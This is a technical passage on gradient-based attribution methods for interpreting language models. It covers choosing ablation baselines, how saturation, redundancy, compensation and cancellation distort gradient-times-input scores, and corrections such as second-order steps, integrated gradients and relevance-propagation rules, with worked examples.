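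The main limit of the mask is that it stands for an unknown token rather than an absent concept. If someone masks "dialysis" in a note about a patient who receives it three times a week, the model may infer the word from the context, and the concept "kidney failure" may stay active. Masking a word can also change the activations of many other concepts.

For direct changes to concepts, Madsen and colleagues therefore instead require the new value to lie within the range of observed activations or come from a sample of them. Zero seems to meet this requirement in Steerling-8B, since only a few of the known concepts contribute at any token. An analyst can still use the mask indirectly, by masking every passage that suggests the concept, running the model again and taking the resulting concept activation as the baseline. This works like a matched prompt, except that the analyst doesn't have to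 write one.

One can also train the baseline and leave the model unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Any constant removes the component's information about the input, but a badly chosen one also gives the later layers false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, setting "English prose" to zero might make the later layers process the text as if it were French. The method needs a separate optimisation for each component, which would take too much compute for a large SAE. In the *MIB* results, the simple average did about as well as the optimised constant on GPT-2 and on the known circuit, but worse on multiple choice.

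### Choosing a baseline and testing the choice

The baseline should follow from the comparison the analyst wants to make. It helps to complete the sentence "the output is higher than it would have been if ..." before computing anything.

The right baseline depends on what the input is being compared with. For a comparison with a particular alternative, such as a plural subject, the baseline should come from a matched prompt. For a comparison with ordinary text, it should be the average activation over texts of the relevant kind. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use average activations in their audits of misbehaving models. For a comparison with the concept's absence, zero is reasonable for a rarely active SAE latent, but a projection needs the average over texts without the concept. For input tokens, the mask token is the best choice if the model was trained with it.

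Another common rule is to pick a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole prediction. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) used a black image partly for this reason. The rule makes sense when the output is a probability, but it doesn't help with a single logit, because a logit's zero point is arbitrary.

Testing how much the choice matters is cheap, because the gradient doesn't depend on the baseline. Moving a concept's baseline from $a_i^0$ to $b_i^0$ changes its score by exactly

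$$(a_i^0 - b_i^0)\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

so a second set of scores needs no further backward pass. One can compute the scores with two or three defensible baselines and report which concepts stay near the top, which drop out and which change sign. The turnover should then be compared with the turnover from resampling the prompts. If switching baselines changes the list much more than resampling does, any claim about the ranking has to name the baseline.

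The scores change linearly with the baseline, so only real ablations can reveal a threshold between the concept's actual activation and the baseline. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the strength of an intervention for this reason. When they added noise to GPT-2's input embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5, the consistency of the resulting circuits varied most at about 0.2. For a concept, one would set its activation to several values between the actual one and the baseline and plot the output.

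Distant baselines need one more control, because any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares each ablation with other perturbations of the same size at the same place. The equivalent control for a concept is to move the hidden state as far as the ablation does, but in random directions. If the random moves lower the output as much as the ablation does, the drop is not evidence that the concept mattered.

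## Saturation, redundancy and cancellation: when the gradient misses the effect

Even with a well-chosen layer, output, concept and baseline, a gradient-times-input score can be wrong if the slope changes between the actual activation and the baseline. The most harmful errors are near-zero scores for concepts that matter, because a researcher who shortlists concepts by score will leave them out. Saturation, redundancy and cancellation can each cause this error. Ablating the concept on its own reveals saturation and cancellation, but not redundancy.

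### Saturation

Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \exp(-5x)$ at $x = 1$. The function rises steeply from 0, then its output levels off just below 1. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is $5\exp(-5)$, so the gradient-times-input score is only 0.034, nearly 30 times too small.

| Activation | Effect of ablation | Score |
|---|---|---|
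| 0.1 | 0.393 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

Above an activation of 0.2, a stronger concept gets a lower score even though removing it has a larger effect. Someone comparing two prompts could therefore conclude that the model relied on the concept less in the prompt where it was more active.

In a transformer, saturation is a particular problem in the softmax inside each attention head. The head scores each token that might supply information by taking the dot product of that token's key vector with the query vector of the token receiving the information. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the head uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

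Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, $z_j$ its matching score, and $c_j$ the rate at which the target output rises with that weight. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, give the slope with respect to the matching score in a form that simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between token $j$ and the weighted average over all tokens. The slope is tiny when $s_j$ is close to 0, because the factor in front is tiny, and also when $s_j$ is close to 1, because token $j$ then makes up almost the whole average and the bracket is tiny.

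An attention head that divides its attention between two tokens, with a matching score 6 higher for the first, gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If ablating a concept lowers the first token's score by 8, its weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.020. At the ablated state the slope is 0.105, so the predicted change back to the original is 0.84, close to the actual 0.878. This is one reason attribution patching can give different results depending on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

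The gradient can also overshoot. If the two matching scores start equal, the same drop of 8 lowers the weight from 0.5 to almost 0. The slope at the starting point is 0.25, its maximum, so the gradient predicts a fall of 2, which is impossible because a weight must stay between 0 and 1.

A saturated attention weight doesn't distort the score of a concept in the content the head copies, because that concept acts through the value vectors. But the score can vanish if the concept helps determine which token the head copies from, for instance by marking a token as the subject of the sentence, because it then acts through the queries and keys.

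Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in the language model Pythia-12B. They used two prompts, one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other which country Beijing is in. For every attention head and token, they patched the query, key, value and output separately and compared the ranking of the true effects with the gradient's ranking. The gradient's ranking placed many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of the missed queries and keys changed an attention weight considerably, which suggests saturation.

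Their repair recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards:

$$\sum_k (s_k^{\text{patched}} - s_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_k}$$

In the two-token example, the repaired estimate would use the true change of −0.878 instead of −0.020. Repairing the estimates for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes, and it accounted for most of the improvement in this test. But the repair handles only the softmax directly after the patched component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network. The repair is also harder to apply to concepts, because a concept in the hidden state feeds many heads and would need its own attention calculation in each.

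An unsuitable target output can make every score zero. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an intervention moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones. Syed and colleagues point out that this divergence is zero for the unaltered run and can't be negative. The unaltered run is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every component. A token's log-probability has a milder version of this problem, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that token.

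Lowering the concept activation in steps can reveal saturation. In the exponential example, the output is 0.993 at full activation, 0.918 at half, 0.632 at a fifth and 0 at zero. A saturated output typically changes little at first and then drops steeply. If an attention weight in some head starts near 0 or 1 and changes a lot during the ablation, that head is a likely source of the saturation.

### Hand-built networks with known answers

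In a trained model, it is hard to tell whether a zero score is an error or the model ignored the input. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one symbol at a time and keeps information in memory cells. In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", as in "accb", or one of three similar pairs.

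One of the networks solves this task by counting. Each symbol changes a counter by $\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is a weight that Hao varied. Tanh levels off at 1, so a large $u$ saturates the counters without changing the classifications. As $u$ increased, the score of "a" fell. At $u = 8$, where the slope of tanh is about 0.0000005, gradient times input scored every symbol zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$, because its path from the baseline passes through the steep part of the curve.

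Averaging the slope does not help if the saturation is extreme. Another of Hao's networks predicts the next closing bracket in a string, and its weights are so large that one crucial step works almost like a switch. All the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave only zeros. The slope is probably nonzero only on a tiny stretch of the path, so a numerical average over a limited number of points can easily miss it.

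Hao built a second network for the task with pairs of symbols, which works as a state machine and replaces its stored state after each symbol. Both networks classify every string correctly. To compare attribution methods, Hao removed the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the scores and repeated this until the string contained none of the four pairs. The table gives the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

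| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion (ablating one symbol at a time) | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random scores | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

On the state machine, gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol and did no better than chance. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its gradients are informative. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because Hao chose extreme weights that ordinary training might not produce, and scored input symbols rather than concepts.

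### Redundancy

Now let the target output be

$$m = \min(a + b,\ 1)$$

with $a = b = 1$. The two concepts might be "kidney failure" and "dialysis" in a discharge note, if either would be enough for the model to predict death. Their sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either has no effect and both scores are zero. Ablating one concept leaves the sum at 1, so the output still doesn't change. Ablating both lowers it by 1.

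The scores match the single-concept ablations exactly, so someone who used those ablations to check them would find no error and conclude that neither concept mattered. The same thing happened in Hao's counting network with the string "aacb". Either "a" can form a pair with the "b", so gradient times input and occlusion both gave each "a" a score of zero.

Redundancy can also arise within a single attention head. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. Ablating the first token's matching score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0. The slope formula gives zero for the first two tokens even though neither weight is saturated, because each token's value equals the weighted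 average.

To test whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues took attention heads in which several tokens contributed substantially to the output. They ablated the two largest matching scores separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the change right after the softmax, so later layers could not compensate. Because they selected cases with several contributing tokens, the result shows that redundancy occurs in attention but not how much of all attention it affects. Arora and colleagues report that *GIM* is based on the view that softmax gradients of this kind are a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models.

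A score of zero for a redundant concept may be right or wrong, depending on what the score is for. Edin and colleagues argue that it is wrong, using an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Removing one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, but most people would hold both responsible. By the same reasoning, a concept that contributed to the output deserves credit even if another would have sufficed. Edin and colleagues do not extend this credit to a component that starts contributing only after an ablation, because it played no part in the original output.

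However, zero is correct if the score is meant to predict what happens when someone removes a concept, because deleting "dialysis" from the model's computation won't change the prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether the prediction depends on the patient's illness also needs to know that the two concepts together are decisive.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for a missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely token changed. Later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the replaced layer was in the middle of the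 network, where this compensation was strongest.

Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues had trained this model without dropout.

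The 70% figure is for whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define compensation as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. On average, the model partly compensated for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the logit of the correct token went up after the ablation.

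Part of the compensation comes from normalisation alone, because removing a head's output usually shortens the last hidden state, and the rescaling then enlarges everything else. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and $D$ for the change in the head's direct contribution, the formula from Rushing and Nanda for a head in the last layer is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

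If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They consider this estimate rough because the raw percentages varied so much that they limited each one to between 0 and 100%.

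Gradual and sudden compensation affect the gradient score differently. In the table, a concept with an activation of 1 contributes 1 directly, and a later layer responds to it.

| Later layer's response | Output | Score | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| gradual: subtracts 70% of the concept | $a - 0.7a$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| sudden: a backup starts once $a$ falls below 0.5 | $a + \max(0,\ 1 - 2a)$ | 1 | 0 |

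The gradient fully reflects a backup that compensates gradually, because that backup already responds at the actual activation. A backup that starts only below a threshold doesn't affect the slope, so the score includes the concept's full contribution even though ablation shows no effect. A high score with no effect under ablation is therefore not always a false alarm. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation grew roughly in proportion to the lost contribution across prompts, which fits a gradual response but doesn't rule out a threshold within each prompt.

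The clearest sign of redundancy is that ablating concepts together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual ablation effects. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, because 64 active latents already form 2,016 pairs. One can start by grouping concepts with related meanings, such as those about kidney disease, and ablating each group as a whole. To detect compensation, one can compare a component's direct contribution to the logit with the effect of ablating it. If the contribution is large but the effect is small, other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation.

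### Cancellation

A concept may raise a logit directly and lower it indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −2.9, the total is +0.1. The gradient adds up the same two effects, but it only approximates the indirect one, because that runs through nonlinear layers. If it overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate becomes

$$3 - 1.05 \times 2.9 = -0.045$$

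which is less than half the true size and has the wrong sign. If it understates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is +0.245, more than twice the truth. In general, the relative error of the indirect effect is multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total, here 29, so 5% becomes 145%.

Partial cancellation distorts the estimate much less. In the gradual example above, where a later layer subtracts 70% of the concept, overestimating the subtraction by 5% lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.265, an error of about 12%.

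Opposing effects are common enough in language models to matter. One source is the late feed-forward layers that lower the leading token's logit. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this behaviour to small sets of neurons. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of that head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differ between prompts, so one can't correct for a fixed list of them. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

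Kramár and colleagues propose a fix called GradDrop. It computes the scores once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes every indirect route through the layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose that the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Leaving out that layer gives an estimate of 3. Leaving out the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 34 runs gives the faulty −0.045. The result is

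$$\frac{3 + 34 \times 0.045}{35} \approx 0.13$$

The component no longer disappears from the ranking, but 0.13 is close to the true value of 0.1 only by coincidence. With a perfectly accurate gradient, the method would have given 0.18. GradDrop helps find components, but it does not measure their effects, and it discards the sign.

It also requires a backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results cuts the computation by almost half. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranking of the neurons that the plain gradient had missed most badly. For the three worst cases, Kramár and colleagues calculated ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect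 routes.

Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. For single pairs of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using GradDrop together with the softmax repair. For averages, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and the plain gradient for neurons.

Averaging scores over prompts can also make effects cancel. A concept that raises the output by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others has an average score of zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates. This gives the concept a nonzero score, but random errors no longer cancel either, so the signed average is worth reporting as well.

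Comparing the concept's direct contribution to the logit with its full gradient score often reveals cancellation without any ablation. If the direct contribution is 3 and the full score is close to zero, the score is a small difference between large numbers, and even its sign is unreliable. The comparison can't detect cancellation between two indirect routes, as in the third neuron.

### How inaccurate scores can still find the right components

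Gradient scores can still be useful despite these failures. The scores of Syed and colleagues, for example, recovered known circuits well even though they matched the true patching effects only loosely ($R^2 = 0.27$ on the Python documentation task).

They examined the connection with the largest score by moving its activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's. The output rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope greatly overstated the total change. This is the reverse of saturation, because the curve is steep at the actual activation and flat near the baseline. Other outliers behaved in the same way. Such errors exaggerate a connection's importance but don't cause it to be missed.

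Recovering a circuit requires only separating the connections that matter from those that don't. In the made-up example below, three of the ten connections matter.

| Connection | True effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| seven others | 0 | 0 |

The scores explain 26% of the variance in the true effects, but the three highest scores belong to exactly the three connections that matter. C has the highest score although it matters least of the three, and its score overstates its effect tenfold. $R^2$ is low because it depends on squared errors, so one large overestimate can dominate it. In the circuit test, the size of a score makes no difference once a connection is selected.

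Real scores separate less cleanly, but the pattern is similar. In a task where GPT-2 has to choose the right name, Syed and colleagues found only six connections outside the known circuit with scores beyond ±0.25. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important component will often stay among the top ones despite a large error in its effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misranked, because compensation may reduce one component's effect much more than another's.

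The circuit test also has weaknesses. People worked out the reference circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect. They measured the $R^2$ of 0.27 on only one of their three tasks, so the scores could be more or less accurate on the other two.

Of the errors that remain, underestimates are more serious than overestimates. Overestimates waste some computing time, but a real ablation soon exposes them. Syed and colleagues got better results by running the slower search on the connections selected with the gradient than by using the gradient alone. But this second search can't recover a connection that was excluded because it scored near zero. To check whether important components are missing, one has to intervene on some of the low-scoring components, for instance by patching random subsets of them.

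## Detecting and correcting errors of the gradient

Ablating every low-scoring concept would reveal many of the effects that the gradient missed, but it would lose the time saved by using the gradient. A quicker check is to compute a second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes.

### Measuring how fast the slope changes

The Taylor expansion that produced the score also contains its leading error. In the notation used so far, the decomposition by Zhang and Wang is

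$$E_i = s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^2\, v_i^\top H v_i + \Phi_i$$

where $E_i$ is the true effect of ablation, $s_i$ the score, $\delta_i$ the distance to the baseline and $\Phi_i$ a remainder that grows with the cube of that distance. The matrix $H$ covers everything the model computes between the concept and the target output. Zhang and Wang tried replacing it with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to get. The two quantities differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone left errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

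For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, $H$ has almost 17 million entries at a single token, but the formula uses only one number computed from it. Computing that number takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient $g$ in a form that can itself be differentiated. The second differentiates the product $g \cdot \delta_i v_i$ to give the Hessian–vector product $H \delta_i v_i$, whose dot product with $\delta_i v_i$ is the required number. On Pythia-410M, scoring all the components of a prompt took 0.8 seconds without the correction and 2.2 seconds with it.

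Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the size of the correction with the size of the original score:

$$R_i = \frac{\delta_i^2\,|v_i^\top H v_i|}{2\,|s_i|}$$

Despite its name, a high reliability score means that the estimate is unreliable. At a reliability score of 0.1, the correction would change the attribution by a tenth. At 1, the correction is as large as the attribution itself, so even the sign is in doubt. For the saturated function $1 - \exp(-5x)$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of zero, the slope is $5e^{-5}$ and the second derivative is $-25e^{-5}$, which gives a reliability score of 2.5.

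Zhang and Wang suggest a threshold of 0.3. They tested it on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The threshold flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, and about 3% of those below the threshold. A low value is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high value is only a reason to check the estimate more closely.

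The share of components the threshold flags depends on the model and the task. In another test, it flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting only those lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. The reliability score is a poor guide to the size of an error. In the exponential example, the true error is 28 times the gradient score, but the reliability score is only 2.5.

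### One correction step or several

Applying the correction once raises the estimate for the exponential function from 0.034 to 0.118, still far below the true effect of 0.993. The second derivative and the slope are both small at $x = 1$ because the curve has almost levelled off there.

To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the distance to the baseline into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and its correction at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. Five steps, starting at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, give a total of 0.867. More than half of this comes from the last step, where the curve is steep.

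A single step can also make an estimate worse. Suppose we start at $x = 0$ and estimate the effect of raising $x$ to 1. The slope at $x = 0$ is 5, so the gradient predicts a rise of 5, about five times the true rise. The second derivative is −25, so the corrected estimate is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which has the wrong sign. Five steps from $x = 0$ give a reasonable 0.786. The reliability score is 2.5 at both ends of the curve, so we can't use it to predict whether one step will help or overshoot. When the score is well above the threshold, it is safer to use several steps or an ablation.

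### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses only first derivatives but collects them along the whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for input features. For concepts, with $a$ for the list of actual activations and $a^0$ for their baselines, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(a^0 + t\,(a - a^0)\big)}{\partial a_i}\,dt$$

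As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, all the concepts move together in a straight line from their baselines to their actual values. At each moment the output changes at a rate that is a sum of one term per concept. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the total change in the output, and each concept's score is its own part of that total. This is why the scores are complete:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(a) - F(a^0)$$

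The part of the hidden state that the concepts leave unexplained stays fixed along the path, so it receives no share.

A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the slope at a few points. For the exponential function, using the midpoints of five equal steps gives 0.953. The result depends heavily on where the points lie. Using the end of each step nearer the actual activation gives 0.578, while using the end nearer the baseline gives 1.571. Checking whether there are enough points takes only two forward passes, because completeness means the scores should sum to the difference between their outputs. A match doesn't prove that each score is accurate, since errors in different concepts can cancel.

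| Method | Backward passes | Estimate (true effect 0.993) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.034 |
| One second-order step | 2 | 0.118 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | 0.867 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | 5 | 0.953 |
| Integrated gradients, ten midpoints | 10 | 0.983 |

If the curve is exactly flat at the input, the second derivative can't correct the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from $x = 1$ onwards. At $x = 2$ both the slope and the second derivative are zero, so the score is zero and one correction step adds nothing. The reliability score is zero divided by zero, and Zhang and Wang flag any score of exactly zero. Only a method that evaluates derivatives elsewhere on the path can find the effect. Integrated gradients with four midpoints gives exactly 1, and five second-order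 steps give 0.8, because two of their five starting points lie on the slope.

Completeness doesn't determine the scores uniquely. For the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. Shapley values, which average over every order of switching the inputs on, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective, but argue from general principles that the straight path is the natural choice. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and their own characterizations need additional assumptions.

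### How the corrections performed on language models

Zhang and Wang tested their corrections on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose the right name in a sentence with two people, continue a range of years or complete a fact. The target output was the log-probability of the correct token. The second prompt swapped the names in the name task and replaced one token with a random one in the other tasks. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

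| Model and task | Gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

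For Pythia-410M on the name task, one step overshot and doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the unusually large distance between the activations on the two prompts. Three steps were enough to fix the problem, and using more than ten brought little further improvement.

The results on facts are disappointing for every method. Integrated gradients ran on one component at a time, a procedure that must reproduce the true effect exactly if it uses enough points. But its error on Pythia-410M's name task was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Too few points therefore can't explain most of the remaining error, and some of it probably has nothing to do with curvature.

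The correction looks better on typical components than on the most important ones. Across all attention heads, one step lowered the median relative error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nanda had found gradient estimates to be bad for entire residual-stream vectors, and for these the error fell from 45% to 14% in Pythia-410M. For neurons measured after their activation function, it fell only from 4.3% to 4.0%. Zhang and Wang suggest that the model's response is nearly linear after the activation function, which leaves little curvature to correct.

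The gradient underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens, which helps the model identify which name has already occurred twice. The head's true effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th. A shortlist of twenty would therefore have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and moved the head up to 12th. The correction barely changed the overall rank correlation between estimated and true effects, but it recovered all twenty of the most important heads, up from nineteen with the gradient alone.

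For SAE latents, the plain scores had smaller errors. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2, and the plain scores already correlated with the true effects at above 0.999. The correction cut the average error by more than 80%, which matters only to someone who needs exact amounts rather than a ranking. These results come from one small model on one task, and Guo and colleagues found much weaker correlations for latents in the Gemma-2 models.

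### One concept at a time or all at once

With several concepts, integrated gradients can be computed in two ways. Moving all the concepts together, as in the definition above, divides the total difference in output among them. Moving one concept while the others keep their actual values estimates the effect of ablating that concept alone. Two of the earlier examples, with all activations at 1 and all baselines at 0, show how much the results can differ.

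| Output | Each concept moved alone | Both moved together |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1 a_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(a_1 + a_2,\ 1)$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Moving the concepts together thus reveals the redundant pair in the second row, which the gradient and single ablations both miss.

Moving the concepts one at a time is seldom worth the computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so computing the gradient at ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a whole task would take about 25 days on one GPU. Ablating each head takes one forward pass per head and gives the exact effect of removing it.

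The same arithmetic applies to second-order corrections. If only one concept has a suspicious reliability score, ablating it is both cheaper and more accurate than correcting its score. The correction saves time only when a single Hessian–vector product serves many concepts. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut, in which they compute the product for all components together and read off each component's part. But that part is

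$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i \sum_j \delta_j\,(v_i^\top H v_j)$$

which includes concept $i$'s interactions with all the others as well as its own curvature. For the output $a_1 a_2$, each concept's own curvature is zero, so its score of 1 needs no correction. The shortcut subtracts 0.5 from each and arrives at the joint result, 0.5 and 0.5. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use an established way around this problem, which is to flip the signs of the $\delta_j$ at random and average over several products. The interaction terms then tend to cancel, but strong interactions leave a lot of noise.

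### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Another family of methods keeps the single backward pass but changes how it is computed. The oldest is layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this method passes the output back layer by layer so that the contributions in every layer still add up to the logit. The earlier repair by Ali and colleagues, which treats normalisation factors and attention weights as constants, belongs to this family.

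*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the activations on two prompts by a propagation coefficient instead of the gradient.

| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | treat the divisor as a constant |
| Attention | treat the attention weights as constants |
| Activation function | replace the slope with output divided by input |
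| Product of two activations | give each factor half the usual amount |

The third rule deals with saturation. It uses output divided by input, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the actual point. For the exponential function at $x = 1$, this slope is 0.993, so the score against a baseline of zero is 0.993, which is exactly right. With a baseline of 0.5, the true effect of moving from 1 to 0.5 is 0.075, but the rule gives 0.5 × 0.993 = 0.497, nearly seven times the true effect. The plain gradient gives 0.017, which is too small but closer.

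The rules make the estimates much more accurate for some parts of a model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models, again using the task of choosing the right name. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the new ones. Gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for the outputs of attention layers. On SAE latents in Pythia-70M, the method needed only one backward pass to find circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points.

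Treating attention weights as constants gives a concept a score of zero for a head if the concept's only role is to attract attention to the right token, because it doesn't change what the head copies from that token. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, therefore sends half the credit through the attention weights.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that this variant can score two networks differently even though they compute the same function. Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which makes the output 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two. AttnLRP splits the credit in half at every multiplication:

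| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of ablation, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Gradients can't have this problem, because they depend only on the function. Gradient times input also gives 24 for each factor here, which matches the ablations but makes the total three times too large. Halving the credit corrects the total, but the scores then no longer match the single ablations.

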